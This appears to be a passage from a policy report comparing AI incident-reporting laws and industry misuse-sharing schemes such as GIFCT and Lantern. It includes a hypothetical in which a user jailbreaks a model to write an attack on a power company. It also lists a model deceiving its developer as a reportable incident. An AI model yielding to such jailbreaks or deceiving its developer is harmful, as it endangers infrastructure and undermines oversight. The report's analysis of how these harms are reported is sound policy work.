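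Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, has blocked a longer renewal. He wants it to ban officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. In November, three dozen business groups asked Congress to renew the Act for ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). The groups hoped to attach the renewal to the yearly defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Their chances may improve in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Maggie Hassan, whom Matishak expects to lead the committee, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension.

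Daniel has not seen much change in how companies share information during the dispute, but he suspects the uncertainty has discouraged organisations that were thinking of starting. These may include AI developers without an established sharing programme.

ANCHOR-CI may also leave companies without legal protection. It is the Department of Homeland Security's replacement for CIPAC, the council through which infrastructure companies had met officials since 2006. Andersen said in February that the new framework would allow working groups on particular subjects. CIPAC's rules let companies and officials meet in private, but if a provider wrongly names a customer as suspicious at a closed meeting, the customer could still sue unless the 2015 Act or another law covers what the provider said.

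### Three sets of reporting rules

In a voluntary exchange, a company can withhold an embarrassing incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how its signatories will do so.

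| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury caused by stolen or altered model weights or by loss of control of a model; a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Closely follows California's list | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches |
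| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Whether other companies learn of it | Only from anonymised yearly summaries | Only from the office's yearly reports | The code does not require anyone to tell them |

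California law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve particular dangers, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

To see how the rules treat misuse, suppose a man uses a new jailbreak to get a model to write a working attack on a regional power company. The provider's filter misses it, but offline monitoring finds the conversation the next morning. The provider bans the man, repairs its filter and warns the power company, which fixes the vulnerability before he tries to attack. The same jailbreak also works on two other companies' models.

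The provider would not have to report this in California because nobody died or was injured, the catastrophe did not happen, and the user rather than the model deceived the provider. The 24-hour deadline does not apply either, because it covers only events that count as critical safety incidents.

The answer would probably be the same in New York, though it might have been different under the bill that the state's legislature first passed in June 2025. That version counted unauthorised use of a model, or a critical failure of its safeguards, if the event gave clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the definition into line with California's.

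Under the EU code, an incident must have led to one of the listed harms, so the provider would have nothing to report here. It might still have to update the safety report it gives the AI Office if the jailbreak showed that its earlier risk assessment was wrong. If the man had instead broken into the power company's network and copied files before anyone noticed, this could count as a serious cybersecurity breach, with a first report due within five days. It would probably still not count in California or New York.

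None of the three would get the jailbreak to the other two companies in time to help them. The provider could still warn them voluntarily.

Lawmakers could extend the rules to attacks that a provider stops. Officials would then hear about weaknesses before someone gets hurt and could alert other developers. But providers stop misuse every day, and Anthropic's study of cyber misuse alone covered 832 banned accounts. If every case required a report, officials would have trouble finding the important ones, and a company might search less thoroughly for misuse to avoid the paperwork. A rule limited to jailbreaks above a certain level on a shared severity scale would avoid much of this, provided that someone other than the company could check the rating.

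A broader rule could also affect honest researchers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) found that none of ten state bills on advanced AI protected people who use a model for security research. Michigan's bill, for example, would make developers plan for cyberattacks "assisted by" a model. A cautious developer might respond by blocking a researcher who has permission to test a system.

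Federal standards are still under discussion. At a meeting on 12 November, Trump's task force considered how developers should report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, and how banks and energy companies could report AI-powered attacks without worrying about legal consequences. EconoTimes, relying on a Reuters report, described these as possible approaches that had not been adopted as rules.

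### Senator Warner's bill

In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which defines an incident more broadly. It would count any event that "materially increases" the risk that an AI system endangers life, health, property or the environment. The attack on the power company would probably qualify even though the provider stopped it.

Reporting would be voluntary, however. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have a year to create a public database of incidents and a confidential way for companies, researchers and others to report them. NIST would leave out the names of those affected unless they agreed to be named, and would consult the developer before publishing a safety incident. Reports would be exempt from public-records requests. Other companies could learn from the database, but NIST's review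 would probably be too slow for urgent warnings.

The bill also treats a method of getting around a model's safety measures as a security vulnerability. NIST and CISA would have to include these vulnerabilities in the public catalogues of software flaws as far as practicable, and develop other procedures for the rest. This could give jailbreaks standard reference numbers, so two companies could tell whether they were dealing with the same one.

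A pilot programme would have the National Security Agency (NSA) share threat information for at least three years with American companies that provide AI services to federal agencies. The subjects would include foreign governments' use of AI for propaganda and hacking, and covert copying of models. The NSA could not choose participants in a way that gave one company an advantage over another. The programme would mostly not cover domestic fraud gangs.

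Another part of the bill is compulsory and may be harder to pass. Developers would have to give the NSA access to their most dangerous models, including the weights, at least 21 days before release. A company that broke this rule would have a week to withdraw the model and provide the access, after which it could be fined at least $100,000 a day.

The bill has not become law. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, a senator will have to reintroduce it.

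## Shared databases against child abuse and terrorist material

Social media companies exchanged evidence about misuse years before AI companies did. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which four companies founded in 2017, runs a database that helps its members recognise known terrorist images and videos. In 2023, the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works on child safety, launched Lantern, a programme through which companies warn each other about child sexual exploitation. Both organisations publish yearly figures, so outsiders know more about these exchanges than about the Frontier Model Forum's.

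### How a hash finds a known file

A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. Identical files have identical hashes, so if one company shares the hash of a video it found, others can recognise the video without receiving a copy. With an ordinary hash, changing even one pixel produces a completely different fingerprint and avoids a match. A perceptual hash records roughly what a picture looks like, so it changes only a little when someone shrinks or compresses the picture.

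One simple kind of hash reduces a picture to a small grey grid and records, at 64 points, whether the next square is lighter or darker, which gives a string of 64 ones and zeros. A compressed copy might differ from the original in three places, while two unrelated pictures differ in about 32 on average. The company decides how many differences still count as a match. If unrelated pictures had random hashes, a company that compared uploads with 329,000 stored pictures and allowed ten differences would wrongly match about 3,300 of every million harmless uploads. If it allowed only five, it would wrongly match about one in seven million, but more edited copies would get through. Longer hashes make chance matches rarer, though the company still has to choose a limit.

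GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) explains how a discovery at one company leads to a match at another. Company A finds a video made by a terrorist group, and its software calculates the hash, from which nobody can rebuild the video. If the video fits GIFCT's rules, A adds the hash and a label to the database, but no information about the user who posted it. Later, someone uploads the same video to company B. B's software hashes the upload, finds A's entry and sends the upload to a reviewer, who confirms the match and applies B's own rules.

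At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes of roughly 408,000 distinct items, nearly all of them images and videos. GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025) also counted 408,000 distinct items, although the database grew by about 123,500 hashes between the two counts, so many of the new hashes were probably for altered copies of files members already knew. The database has 90,772 hashes connected with the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, which the attacker livestreamed.

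GIFCT members can add hashes quickly after an attack. When a man livestreamed a stabbing near Moscow on 16 December 2025, GIFCT's board activated its emergency procedure, and members had added 6,652 hashes by the end of the year. However, GIFCT's figures for the database do not include how many posts or accounts members removed after finding a match, so they do not measure what the sharing achieves.

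### Lantern's signals about people

Lantern's members also share hashes, but they can share evidence about accounts and behaviour as well. Such a signal might be a username, a link, a code word that offenders use, or a report that someone keeps trying to move conversations with children to another app. In one case from the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, Meta investigated a network that appeared to be selling abuse material. It reported the network to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives such reports, and shared signals through Lantern. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used the signals to find 18 connected accounts, which it closed and reported to the authorities. Microsoft found several related Xbox accounts.

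Block would have struggled to recognise the payments without Meta's evidence, since a money transfer looks much the same whatever it pays for. AI companies have the same problem when a criminal divides a fraud among several models. In another case, Meta's signals helped Roblox, a gaming company, find other accounts belonging to a user it had already banned. OpenAI's own system failed to do this with the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

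| | GIFCT's database | Lantern |
|---|---|---|
| Members at the end of 2025 | 39, though not all use the database | 31 |
| Material | Hashes of images, videos and documents | Links, hashes, keywords, prompts, account details |
| Growth in 2025 | About 123,500 hashes | 983,602 signals |
| Total | About 2.4 million hashes | About 2 million signals since 2023 |
| Accounts acted on in 2025 | No figure | About 31,500 |

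Lantern has since grown to 35 participants, according to the Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing*. The count of accounts covers only action by companies that received a signal, not the company that sent it. It is a minimum because companies report results voluntarily.

Lantern's members shared nearly as many signals in 2025 as in all the time before, but they acted against fewer accounts than in 2024. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* counted 102,082 such accounts, more than three times the figure for 2025. The Tech Coalition warns that changes in how companies use signals and track results affect comparisons between years. A single investigation can also make a large difference. The Tech Coalition's *Announcing Lantern* reports that during the pilot, links from the storage company MEGA led Meta to remove more than 10,000 profiles, pages and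 accounts.

The mix of signals may be another reason. Only 6,941 of the signals in 2025, or 0.7%, contained account information, and the Tech Coalition wants to reverse the decline in such signals. Links and hashes made up 96% of the total. Most participants read signals through a web page, and only five had connected their own software to Lantern. Nearly 4,000 new signals arrived per working day, far more than an investigator could read. This supports Meserole's argument for sending a few useful warnings instead of a large number of signals.

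### Which AI companies take part

Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025. GIFCT lists Google, Meta and Microsoft among the members that use its hash database or are connecting to it, but not Anthropic. This may be because the database is most useful to services where people post files for others to see. X, which co-founded GIFCT as Twitter, left in 2025 to concentrate on its own safety work.

OpenAI has begun taking part in Lantern, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reported in November. Meta and Microsoft were already members. In 2025 participants shared 5,641 signals labelled as AI-related, up from 327 the year before. Most were links to services that use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people. All of them came from social media companies, so the Tech Coalition planned to recruit more AI companies in 2026 and start a working group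 for them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also jointly commissioned guidance from the Tech Coalition on how an AI system should respond when someone discloses abuse.

AI companies particularly need to recognise new abusive images, because an image generator can produce a different one each time and a hash database has no entry for it. OpenAI therefore released a classifier for such material, which it offers free to approved organisations. In OpenAI's own test on images uploaded by users, the classifier flagged 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool but found about the same number of abusive ones, so a flagged image was about twice as likely to be abusive.

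Early users tested the classifier on their own services. At fal, a company that hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed that 72% of its most confident flags were previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. Neither result shows how much abuse the classifier missed, but both are better evidence than AI companies usually give about a shared safeguard. Smaller organisations can run the classifier through Coop, a free review tool. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that an organisation must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC before it gets access.

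### What would work for AI misuse

Hash matching works because people keep posting the same files. Someone spreading a video of an attack can crop it or change the colours, but viewers must still be able to recognise what it shows. Prompts are easier to change. A fraudster can have a model reword a request a thousand ways in a few minutes, and each version will have a different hash but get much the same answer. Malicious code is nearly as easy to change, as GTG-20006 showed by constantly rebuilding its malware.

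Hashes would still catch some AI misuse, such as prompts built into malware and templates that scammers reuse. A provider could share hashes of those texts without revealing the victims' names. The nearest equivalent of a perceptual hash for reworded prompts is the list of numbers that Clio uses to represent a conversation's meaning. Companies would all have to use the same software to produce comparable numbers, and the numbers might reveal more about the original text than a hash does.

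Lantern's account signals are a closer model for AI companies. If one provider has linked an email address or payment card to a fraud, another provider can start its search there, even if the prompts have nothing in common. Such details soon become outdated, so companies also need to compare how offenders behave. In 2025 Lantern set up groups in which investigators review real cases together. One covers the grooming of children in games, and another covers financially motivated abuse. A similar group for AI companies could compare how resellers run their accounts.

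Banks and payment companies can join Lantern but can only receive signals. The Tech Coalition tested this arrangement in a pilot before making it permanent, and it assesses each bank or payment company separately. Western Union, the money-transfer company, says it gets very few leads from the police about people who extort money with sexual images, so it finds Lantern's leads particularly useful. In the invoice case from the first section, the same arrangement would let an AI company warn the gang's banks without giving those banks access to the data of the AI company's other customers.

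Lantern also deals more openly than the Frontier Model Forum with companies that receive warnings without sharing any. Members must contribute regularly by sharing signals, commenting on other members' signals or reporting results, though new members get time to prepare. The number of companies that met this standard rose from 12 in 2024 to 23 in 2025, but only 15 companies shared any signals in 2025. The Tech Coalition names the companies that do not yet contribute regularly, which included Adobe, Cloudflare and Zoom at the end of 2025.

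Companies cooperate unusually easily against child abuse because they largely agree on what to prohibit and gain nothing commercially from tolerating it. Cooperation against terrorism is harder because GIFCT's members define it slightly differently, so they share only severe material that nearly all of them would recognise as terrorist. AI companies would probably also have to start with cases that nearly all of them agree on, such as stolen keys and ransomware, and leave political posts until later.

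### When a shared signal is wrong

If a company wrongly decides that a user is an abuser and shares that decision, the user may lose email, games and payment accounts at other companies too. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights for the Tech Coalition before the launch, warned that sharing makes mistakes more likely because signals lose their context. A signal can include a person's name, date of birth and contact details. If 1% of the account signals from 2025 were wrong, about 70 wrong signals could each set off investigations at several companies.

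Both schemes rely mainly on each member's independent review to prevent this. A Lantern member must check a signal by hand before sharing it, and each recipient must find a violation of its own rules before acting. Lantern does not close any account automatically. GIFCT also lets each member decide what to do about a match. Making these decisions separately also avoids the legal risk of a joint ban.

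Independent review works less well if the second reviewer sees little more than the first company's accusation. Block had new evidence from the payments, but a recipient that finds only an inactive account with the same email address has no evidence of its own to assess. BSR also warned that legal pressure could lead companies to act on every signal automatically, even though the programme is voluntary.

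A hash match also doesn't show why someone posted a file. If a human rights group uploads a terrorist group's execution video as evidence of a crime, its copy has the same hash as the terrorists' copy. In 2020, Statewatch's *The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism* included criticism that the database might be blocking satire, news reports and records of abuses, and that researchers could not check because they had no access to it. Reviewers can avoid blocking such material by mistake only if they look at the whole post, not just whether the files match.

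GIFCT lets members comment on each other's hashes, and most of the comments agree with the original label. But only about 2% of hashes have any feedback, and members choose which ones to comment on, so the agreement is weak evidence that the rest are labeled correctly. Some companies delete the original file when their retention period ends and can then no longer check whether their own hash was right.

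Users can appeal, but only to each company separately. GIFCT requires its members to accept user appeals, and Lantern assesses whether companies applying to join can handle them. Someone who loses accounts on four services would need to win four appeals to recover them all, possibly without knowing that one signal had caused all four bans. Only the company that uploaded a Lantern signal can remove it, and removing it does not reopen accounts that other companies have closed. Members removed 44,210 signals in 2025, but some had reached the end of their storage period, so the total does not show how many were mistakes.

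Civil society groups also raised concerns about the terrorism database's growing use and scope in a letter published by CDT (2020), an American digital rights organisation, and about the risk that governments would use GIFCT to censor speech without going through the courts. The database began with material from groups on the UN's sanctions list for al-Qaida and Islamic State, then added attackers' livestreams in 2019 and later manifestos and branded propaganda. About 92% of hashes now have a label for the type of behaviour involved, and three-quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorism, which is harder to judge than a threat or a filmed killing. GIFCT replies that its rules cover severe material on which members broadly agree, and that it consulted outside experts.

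Lantern has stricter rules about governments. Members promise not to accept signals from officials for the database, to challenge officials' attempts to gain access, and to disclose any such attempt within 14 days. Since 2025, members have also had to take extra care to verify the evidence when the suspected offender is a child, and the Tech Coalition helps them send it only to the company directly affected. AI companies could use the same one-to-one route when an access key may have been stolen.

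Outside checks remain limited. BSR recommended that the Tech Coalition look into independent audits and access for trusted researchers as Lantern matured. The Tech Coalition reviews members every year and has paid BSR for further studies, including one on AI-related signals, but researchers still cannot join the programme. According to VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, GIFCT worked with START, an American research consortium on terrorism, on recommendations for making its database more accurate and transparent, and planned to carry them out during 2025. Neither organisation's latest yearly report gives an error rate. An auditor could estimate one by comparing a few hundred randomly chosen entries with the original evidence, if the companies had kept it.
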